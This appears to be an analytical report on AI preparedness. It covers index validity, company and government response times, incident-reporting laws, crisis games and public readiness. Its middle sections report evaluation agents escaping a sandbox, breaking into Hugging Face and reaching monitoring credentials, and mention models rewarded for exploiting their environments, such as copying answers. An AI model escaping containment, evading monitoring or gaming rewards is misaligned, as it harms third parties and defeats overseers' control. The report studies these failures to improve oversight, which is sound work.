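Later studies had conflicting results. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* reviewed 20 of them, 12 of which examined mortality. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three found no significant relation and three linked higher scores to fewer deaths (one study is counted in two of these groups). But three of the four studies that examined the spread of the virus found less transmission in countries with higher scores.

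Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure deaths. COVID-19 killed mainly old people, and rich countries with high scores tend to have older populations and to record deaths more completely. These differences can distort comparisons. Suppose two countries respond equally well, so that a tenth of the people in each catch the virus, and it kills 5 percent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 percent of the rest. The country with the larger share of people over 65 will still have the higher death rate.

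| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20 percent | 5 percent |
| Deaths per million | 1,080 | 345 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 90 percent | 30 percent |
| Recorded deaths per million | 972 | about 104 |

The older country appears to have done nine times worse, although its response was equally good. If it had responded twice as well and halved its infections, it would still appear to have done nearly five times worse. Good disease surveillance raises both a country's index score and its recorded deaths, so a capacity that the index is meant to measure makes a country look worse in the raw figures.

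Comparing similar countries can reduce the distortion. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (r = −0.55). The index could therefore seem harmful, useless or helpful depending on the date. Places that the virus reached first suffered early however well they had prepared, while advantages such as a strong health system had more time to make a difference later.

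Another way is to correct the figures, as Ledesma and colleagues did in a 2023 study in BMJ Global Health. They used estimates of excess deaths, which include those that officials missed, and adjusted for each country's age structure. They found lower mortality in countries with higher scores. This is better evidence than the early comparisons, but estimates of excess deaths are uncertain for countries that record few of their deaths, and countries with high scores differ from the rest in wealth and much else.

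Even a favourable reading of the index does not explain what happened in the United States in February 2020. The country had some of the world's best laboratories, but faulty test kits and narrow rules on who qualified for a test kept them from finding most COVID-19 cases. Counting laboratories in advance is much easier than predicting whether officials will use them well.

Political leadership and public trust are also hard to score. In a 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another, but no meaningful relation between preparedness indices and infection rates. Trust may matter because most measures against an epidemic require millions of people to cooperate. Some responses to AI, such as stopping the release of a dangerous model, depend on far fewer people, so trust might matter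 less for these than for retraining workers.

### How to check an AI index before the event

The weaknesses of the Global Health Security Index became clear only in a pandemic. For an AI danger that allows no second chance, such a test would come too late. An index could instead be tested on smaller events that happen often. Its developers could predict, for example, how quickly each country's hospitals will patch a serious software flaw, or how quickly a benefits office will pay workers after a large employer replaces them with AI. They would have to set the index's weights and publish the predictions beforehand, because anyone can find weights that fit known results.

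They would also have to decide in advance how to measure the results. A country that uses more AI will probably have more AI accidents, just as countries with older populations had more COVID-19 deaths, so counting accidents alone would make the countries that use AI most look the least prepared. The time from the first sign of a problem to a working response is a fairer measure and closer to the definition of preparedness, though governments would still need to report the first sign honestly.

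A useful index should predict better than a simpler measure, such as income per person. World Bank analysts note that high-income countries dominate the top of the IMF index. Suppose the index and income each correlate at 0.5 with how fast countries respond, and at 0.9 with each other. Among countries with equal incomes, the correlation between the index and response speed would then be about 0.13, so the index would add very little to what income already predicts.

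The number of cases limits what such tests can show. With the 31 jurisdictions in Rost's index, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With nine AI companies, it has to be stronger than about 0.67, so a single event could confirm the AI Safety Index only if its grades predicted the companies' behaviour very well. The institute would do better to combine evidence from many events over several years, such as how quickly each company discloses incidents and whether it delays models that fail its own tests. Where real events are rare, exercises could provide more cases.

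Publishing the tests would give governments and companies a reason to prepare for them and neglect everything else. A ministry might speed up hospital repairs, which the index measures, but not repairs to water systems. Changing the tests each year would make this harder, but would also make scores from different years harder to compare.

Success in small events may not predict success in a large one. A government that repairs its hospitals' software in three days may still fail when hospitals, banks and power stations all need help at once. Failure in a small event is more informative, because a country that responds too slowly to a routine software flaw is unlikely to respond quickly to something much worse. An index that has passed such tests deserves only moderate confidence, and one that fails them should not guide policy.

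## Whether AI companies and governments can detect, decide and act in time

An assessor can learn more about an institution by tracing how it handles one dangerous development, from the first sign to the review afterwards, than from an index that rates it from the outside.

| Step | What an assessor should ask | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | How long after the first sign does someone recognise it? | System logs, and drills with planted problems |
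| Reporting | Does the news reach the people who can act, including outsiders at risk? | Dated messages from the first observer to the decision-maker and the victim |
| Judging | Who can stop the work, and has that person ever done so at a cost to the business? | A named person, written authority, and a record of decisions to stop or continue |
| Responding | How long does the measure take to work everywhere that needs it? | Timed shutdowns and repairs |
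| Reviewing | Does the same failure happen again? | Published findings, outside checks on the repairs, and the delays in the next incident |

Several AI incidents in 2026 left dated records, so an assessor can now measure some of these delays.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. An unreleased research model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

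| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue | 14 before |
| Early July | The agents' activity causes an outage in an internal system | up to 10 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 to 2 after |
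| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the break-in to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 after |

The May date comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and most of the July dates come from Avcioglu's (2026) *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. Sabin (2026) describes the June alert in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. Responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

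OpenAI therefore had 46 days to act after the first sign and 14 after the alert, far longer than it takes to stop an evaluation. Its staff and tools had detected the problem, but nobody grasped how serious it was. OpenAI now says that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", while acknowledging that it is judging with hindsight. To decide whether the staff on call made a reasonable mistake, an assessor would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

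The earlier warning signs also failed to reach the leaders who dealt with the outage in early July, according to Washenko (2026) in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. This matters because several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious breakout is 1 percent before any signs appear, and that each of three signs is five times as likely to appear during a breakout as otherwise. A team that sees one sign should raise its estimate to about 5 percent. Someone who knows of all three should raise it to about 56 percent, if the signs are independent. If three teams each saw a different sign, each could reasonably continue its work even though the company had good reason to stop.

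People had little chance to intervene once the break-in began. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours, whereas OpenAI took eight days to notice. Faster staff alone could not make up that difference, so a company would have to act on the earlier signs or let software stop a run automatically.

OpenAI already had such software. It says the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. This is a sensible way to test a model as long as the systems that contain it do not depend on the same safeguards. On 19 July, agents also got into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. An agent with such access might be able to stop people from seeing what it is doing. OpenAI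 says one lesson is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must work independently of one another.

Hugging Face, the victim, already knew about the attack and had disclosed it by the time OpenAI traced it. A less alert victim might have known nothing until 20 July. In another AI incident that year, the Australian government learned on 10 September that one of its portals had been accessed on 18 June, 84 days earlier. The total delay does not show whether the company responsible was slow to detect the access or slow to report it. A legal deadline could fix slow reporting much more easily than slow detection.

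### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies can decide in advance when they will pause AI development. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress moved faster than its safety procedures.

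Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a more flexible set of responses. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument has some force, because a company that stops alone loses business and influence while the danger continues elsewhere. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company.

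Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Anthropic (2026) says the new version should make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders can check some of the new policy more easily than the old pledge, which relied on Anthropic's own judgement of when its models had reached a new level.

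One goal on the roadmap was to build an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. The company set this goal in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October, 87 days early, after comparing the system with reward programmes that ran from April to September. The archive keeps the original wording, so readers can compare the promise with the result. Still, Anthropic chose the goal, judged whether it had met it and wrote the report. A goal of this kind also doesn't specify what the company will do if it misses the target.

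thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises on which other people had relied, though it did so openly. He reports that some observers now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, because a written commitment lets outsiders see when a company changes course and demand an explanation. Still, Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between February and the end of May, so there were four in 91 days. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes quickly, but a policy that its author can rewrite in a month offers little assurance about a danger two years away.

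Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model and, on 30 November, stopped the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development. A company can evidently pause without a standing promise to do so. The old rule would have been more useful for deciding when to end a pause because, like Pachocki's proposal, it named a condition, which was that adequate safeguards had to be in place.

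EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI research by mid-January 2027. Controls on release are not enough, because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and worked on ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denies this. It says that only the head of the team changed, according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026). A spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological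 and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report as of 18 August, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The dispute is partly about the word "disbanded". Both sides accept that different senior people now handle different risks. TNW describes the change as part of a pattern, because OpenAI had earlier closed its "superalignment" team and its team for AGI readiness, the subject on which Brundage had advised the company. TNW also gives the argument for the new arrangement, which is that a central safety team's warnings can go unread, while specialists who work alongside the engineers may spot problems sooner and have more say in how to fix them.

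That argument applies to noticing and reporting. It is less convincing about the decision to stop, because a specialist inside a product team may have to overrule the colleagues whose work depends on the release. Several specialists could also each judge the risk in their own field acceptable while nobody adds the risks together. An organisation chart cannot show whether a company would stop a release, so an assessor would want to know who can block one, whether the chief executive can overrule that person, and how often each has happened.

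OpenAI has slowed or paused its own work more than once. In early August it slowed work on its next model, Astra, after finding that Astra's cyber abilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. In late August it was still holding back some work while it reviewed its safety practices. Later in the year it paused work again and shelved a planned release. These decisions cost OpenAI money while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so they are better evidence of its willingness to stop than a policy document. But TNW notes that OpenAI did not say who made the August decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came from a reliable procedure or from one worried executive who might later leave.

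### How a government might miss an AI emergency

Some dangers are too large for one company. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US federal government could cope with three of them:

- an AI that speeds up its own development and escapes human control
- a foreign state that steals a powerful model
- a model that anyone can download and use to help make biological weapons

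They wrote a detailed scenario for each danger, then asked whether officials would hear about the danger, tell the right people and be ready to respond.

They found weaknesses at every stage. Under the rules of the time, developers of the most powerful models had to give the government the results of their safety tests, but they had no duty to tell anyone if employees noticed something alarming in another way. Two years later, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The escape was a side effect of the test and not one of its results, so a rule that covered only results might not have required OpenAI to report it.

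A report could also get stuck inside the government. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see the danger. A model that helps to make a virus is easy to recognize as dangerous, but one that is unusually good at AI research sounds like good news, even though it could be the first sign of an intelligence explosion.

The time to respond could be very short. In the first scenario, Wasil and colleagues say that the government should halt development, secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and bring together experts on AI and national security, all within 48 hours. To do this, officials would already need legal authority, secure places to store the weights and the right telephone numbers. They would have far fewer options after a theft, because they cannot delete copies that a foreign state holds, so most of the useful work on theft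 has to be done beforehand.

The study's ten recommendations include regular interviews with employees at the leading companies, a hotline whose staff understand AI, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. It also calls for a dedicated emergency office, written plans with clear triggers, and regular drills. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is similar to the recommendation for inspectors. The main difference is that a government inspector could have a legal right to stay after finding something embarrassing.

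Wasil and colleagues used invented scenarios, and they call the specific takeover story in the first one quite unlikely. They did not time anyone's response. Their study is a good list of things that could go wrong in 2024, but it does not measure how often they would happen.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on a January meeting of experts with two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Participants broadly agreed that serious risks grow as AI systems become more capable and independent, rather than depending on a single milestone. If so, an emergency plan that takes effect only when someone declares that AGI has arrived could start too late.

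### Duties that governments can enforce

The reporting rules in the 2024 study came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Such rules can be fragile because one president can cancel another's order in a day. Laws passed since then are harder to undo, and several set deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Place | What must be reported | Deadline for the first report |
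|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious cybersecurity breaches involving the most powerful general-purpose models | 5 days, under the code of practice for the AI Act |
| California | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| China | Major cybersecurity incidents at critical infrastructure | 1 hour |
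| United Kingdom | No general duty written for AI developers | None |

Any of these deadlines is much shorter than 84 days, but the deadline usually runs from when a company discovers or becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI's staff looked into the alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue, so they evidently did not think it was an emergency. A deadline does little when a company has misjudged a problem, though it makes an honest company report faster once it has recognised one.

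How the law defines an incident matters just as much. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already led to harm. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could spend months disputing whether a break-in during a hacking test would count if it injured nobody. The chief executive of Hugging Face has called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to TNW. A simple duty like this would leave less room for dispute.

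GovAI points out that the laws in California, New York and the EU build on the safety frameworks that companies had already written for themselves. This made the laws easier to pass and to follow. California requires large developers to publish a framework and keep to it, and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can weaken this legal duty by weakening its framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. It could therefore be fined for breaking a promise to pause, but not necessarily if it withdrew the promise first.

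The EU has the strongest powers designed for this purpose. The European Commission can demand information, test a general-purpose model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how quickly it would use them.

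Elsewhere governments would have to adapt general powers. An American president could try to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest and the basis for the reporting rules in Biden's order, but a court challenge might follow within hours. British ministers can issue temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but these lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Chinese regulators can require a security assessment before a company offers certain AI services to the public, and can order it to suspend a service. They have more direct control than Western regulators, though outsiders can see little of how well they detect dangers.

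Governments' ability to act also depends on their technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ specialists who test advanced models, but both have depended largely on companies agreeing to give them access. Their staff numbers are therefore weak evidence of readiness. Better evidence would be how many hours they would need to get access to an unreleased model after a warning, and whether a company could refuse.

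The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in 2026 is voluntary. It can still help if it creates habits and contacts that officials could use in a crisis, and companies can agree to it much faster than Congress can pass a law. But the government cannot fine a company for ignoring it, and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge shows that a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes burdensome. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, so law matters most for companies that are not willing.

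### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In 2026 the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such a channel would be most clearly useful if a cyberattack of unknown origin hit both countries. Each might suspect the other, and a quick message could stop them from retaliating against another victim.

Older hotlines show that such a channel can speed up communication in a crisis, but only if both sides use it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two countries had a defence hotline.

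A message about AI would also be hard to believe, because a government that had launched an attack could falsely blame a rogue AI. The channel would be more useful if the two sides agreed beforehand on what evidence to send with a warning, such as records that the other side's engineers could check. An assessor could look at whether the channel has regular test calls, named staff on duty at all hours and an agreed list of incidents, and measure how long each side takes to reply.

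### What crisis games show

Researchers test these arrangements in simulated catastrophes because they cannot wait for a real one. The American research organisation RAND runs a series of "Day After AGI" games. Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

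*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had found that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

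Participants in every run tried to work out who had attacked, because the responses to the possible attackers were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks at once if it was a rogue AI. Mobilising against China would make it very hard to win its cooperation a week later. Some players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

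The players also found that they could do little. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but did not know which they were, who owned them or whether a selective shutdown was possible. They had no plan for a rogue AI and wanted a way to discuss the threat with China. Players in one run realised that an AI in the telephone network could make it impossible to trust any call. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed.

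The Hugging Face breach makes the players' worry about attribution more credible. OpenAI took about a week after the break-in to trace it to its own agents, even though it owned the models and the systems they ran on. A government that had to collect records from many unwilling companies might take much longer than the week in the game.

A game like this can reveal a missing plan, a gap in legal authority or two departments that each expect the other to act. It cannot show how likely the crisis is, because the designers decide what happens. This game also did not test how quickly investigators could identify the attacker, because players were told the answer at a scheduled point in the second half. Players' requests are only opinions about what would help, so a request for a weapon against a rogue AI does not show that such a weapon could work.

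The choice of players matters too. RAND reports that 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. In another run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues wanted a broad range of experience, which helps with collecting ideas but makes the runs a poor guide to what a real cabinet would do.

RAND plans to give future players some of the tools that earlier players asked for, such as rapid attribution. Comparing games with and without a tool would be closer to an experiment, if the players were similar and nothing else changed. Designers could also have participants act rather than discuss, for example by sending an unannounced mock warning to the real duty officers at a company and a ministry and recording when it first reached someone with the authority to stop a model.

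Other exercises have led to similar requests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers RAND's game about AI and biological threats, lists better disease surveillance, early warning and intelligence among the proposed tools. In spring 2025 the Canadian think tank CIGI and the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet held a full-day exercise on AI and national security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately but calls its findings preliminary. The agreement between these exercises is only modest evidence, because their organisers and players often come from the same small community and have read the same scenarios.

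### Whether institutions are learning

An optimist can point out that OpenAI slowed Astra before releasing it to the public because of what it learned about the model's abilities. The company also published an account of the Hugging Face breach that included warnings it had missed. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) present their RAND game *Two Moonshots* as a way to prepare for crises of this kind, and officials who have played through a simulated crisis may react faster to a real one.

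Critics can answer that the pauses came only after agents had broken into another company, and that staff had known of the escapes since May. Sabin also reports that OpenAI's investigation found a possible cause in the training. Some models had learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their usual tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. In one case, an agent earned full credit by copying the answer from a program it should have recreated. OpenAI could have looked for this earlier, but treated the search as urgent only after an embarrassing failure.

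The pauses fit both views, because a company would stop work after a serious breach whether it was learning or merely reacting. Its behaviour the next time should show which it was doing. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the first known internet access in May and the detection of suspicious activity in July. The company will have learned something if staff stop the next such run within hours of the first sign, but not if they restart after each pause and miss the same kind of warning again. OpenAI's plan to centralise its incident response addresses the right weakness, and outside inspectors could test it by planting warnings.

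The number of reported incidents is a much worse guide. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. More reports could mean that AI systems are getting harder to contain, or that companies have started to look for such incidents.

RAND (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents could become persistent as agents spread through the economy. Frequent small failures would give companies and governments many chances to shorten their response times before they face a loss they cannot undo, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights.

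## Whether the public is ready

Some measures work only if millions of people can do their part, however quickly the government responds. Laid-off workers need enough money to last until they find new jobs, and a warning about a cyberattack does little good if people don't believe it. A country may be strong in one of these respects and weak in another, so it makes sense to measure them separately.

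| Part of public readiness | A direct measure | What surveys usually measure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether people know how AI could affect their own job or benefits | Whether they have heard of AI |
| Judging information | Whether they can pick out false claims in a test | Whether they feel well informed |
| Financial cushion | How many weeks a household can pay its bills without a salary | Whether people expect AI to destroy jobs |
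| Trust | Whether people follow an official warning in a drill | Whether they approve of politicians or companies |
| A say in decisions | Whether consulting the public has changed a decision | What people would like the government to do |

### Awareness and concern

Almost every American has heard of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that only 3 percent had heard nothing about it, while 48 percent had heard "a lot", up from 26 percent in December 2022. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70 percent call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI.

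More people worry about AI than welcome it. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll about the pace of development. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) describes an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post that asked whether AI was good or bad for society.

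| Source | Dates in 2026 | US adults surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | 5,119 | 63 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, 19 percent at about the right pace, 2 percent too slowly |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52 percent feel more concerned than excited, 9 percent more excited, 37 percent equally both |
| Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64 percent think AI is developing too quickly, about 25 percent at the right pace, 8 percent too slowly |
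| The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 57 percent think AI is bad for society, 42 percent good |

The answers depend on the wording. The October poll left almost nobody in the middle, but Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent chose that answer. Only 39 percent said AI does more harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but only 33 percent in the October poll saw a high risk of extinction. Both figures can be right, since people may be concerned about a risk they consider small.

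In a 2025 Gallup survey, 49 percent of respondents called AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use, and another 49 percent called it very different from earlier technologies and a threat to people and society (BetaNews, *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't*, 2025). The second answer combines two claims, so respondents who expected AI to be unprecedented but beneficial had no suitable answer.

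About 40 percent of EU citizens used generative AI at least weekly, according to the Eurobarometer survey of February and March 2026, as reported in HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026). Awareness of AI's uses can be uneven. When the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, about 93 percent had heard of driverless cars, but only 18 percent knew that AI could help to assess claims for welfare benefits. This was the least known use, although it could affect people's income without their seeing it.

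Concern becomes preparedness only when it leads someone to do something useful. A family that fears floods but has no insurance will lose as much as a family that never thought about them. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, but that figure doesn't measure how many have saved money or learned new skills as a result. Concern has also barely changed as AI has become far more capable. Pew Research Center found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, and found the same share in June 2026.

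Public concern can still make it easier to pass laws. Labow reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

### What a canvass of experts can show

In the Elon University study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) asked experts how well people would cope with AI. They invited more than 4,000 technology executives, researchers, critics and policy specialists, and encouraged them to share the survey link. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 386 people answered at least one question.

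Of the respondents, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, and 56 percent thought it would by then influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. They were divided on how well people would adjust, with 53 percent expecting most people to be somewhat or very resilient and 45 percent expecting them to be only a little resilient or not at all. In their essays, the respondents worried most about people losing control over their own choices. Many expected people to accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need for resilience.

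These percentages come from the people who replied, who may not represent experts in general. About 350 people answered each multiple-choice question, so the 45 percent who expected little resilience amount to roughly 160 people, or 4 percent of those invited. The share among all invited experts could be anywhere from 4 percent, if none of those who didn't answer held this view, to about 95 percent, if all of them did. People who are already worried may also be more willing to spend an hour writing about resilience.

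The canvass is more useful as a list of problems to investigate than as a forecast. It did not define "resilient" in a way that would let anyone check the answers later, and each respondent answered for whatever date they had chosen in the first question. But the list includes some problems that a survey of the general public might miss.

### Jobs and savings

The clearest sign of harm to workers so far is among the young. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find a similar effect across the whole workforce, which is why their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

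Other economists question whether AI is the cause. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Both changes would hurt young programmers most. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found in *AI and Jobs* (2025) that unemployment had risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2 percent. But these studies cover the period before capable AI agents, so they are weak evidence about what has happened since.

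A gap in employment need not raise unemployment much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of young workers would normally be in exposed jobs. A 19 percent shortfall in those jobs would then affect nearly 5 percent of young workers (0.25 × 0.19). If four out of five of them find other work, the unemployment rate for young workers rises by only about one percentage point, which economists could easily miss among the usual ups and downs. The young people who settle for worse jobs would still lose out.

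Unemployment insurance helps with short spells between similar jobs. How far it would cover a faster shock depends on where people live. Suppose a household's only earner makes $65,000 a year, or $1,250 a week, and the household spends $1,000 a week and has $13,000 in savings, enough for three months' spending. In 2025 Florida paid at most $275 a week, usually for 12 weeks. Massachusetts would pay half this worker's wage, $625 a week, for 26 weeks.

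| | Florida | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits | $3,300 | $16,250 |
| Weekly shortfall while benefits last | $725 | $375 |
| Time until the savings run out | about 16 weeks | about 29 weeks |
| Time with savings of only $2,000 | under 3 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| Money still missing after a year without work | $35,700 | $22,750 |

In normal times, many people would find a job before the savings ran out. But if AI eliminated the whole occupation, retraining might take a year, and neither state's benefits would last that long. The example is also fairly generous, since only 55 percent of American adults in a Federal Reserve survey for 2024 had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses. The calculation leaves out the cost of health insurance, though a partner's income or severance pay would help.

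Florida can pay unemployment benefits for up to 23 weeks when unemployment is high, but it resets the limit each January, using the rate from the previous July to September. A wave of layoffs that began in October would not extend benefits until 15 months later, unless legislators acted or a federal extension took effect. Adjusting the limit every month would remove most of that delay.

### Arguing with a machine

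During a fast transition, people would have to judge many new claims quickly, some of them from AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people argue. In their main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

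AI moved opinion further than every group of human persuaders did, even though the best of them could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, compared with the control chat | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
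| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Speed explains much of the difference. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

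Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Someone can therefore feel well informed after a conversation full of errors, which is a reason to be cautious about the finding that 70 percent of Americans call themselves knowledgeable about AI.

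However, when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A persuasive campaign a year before an election might therefore have little effect on the result, but one in the last few days could change votes before it wore off. Rapid change would bring more decisions that are made before persuasion has time to fade, such as a vote on emergency powers a week after an attack.

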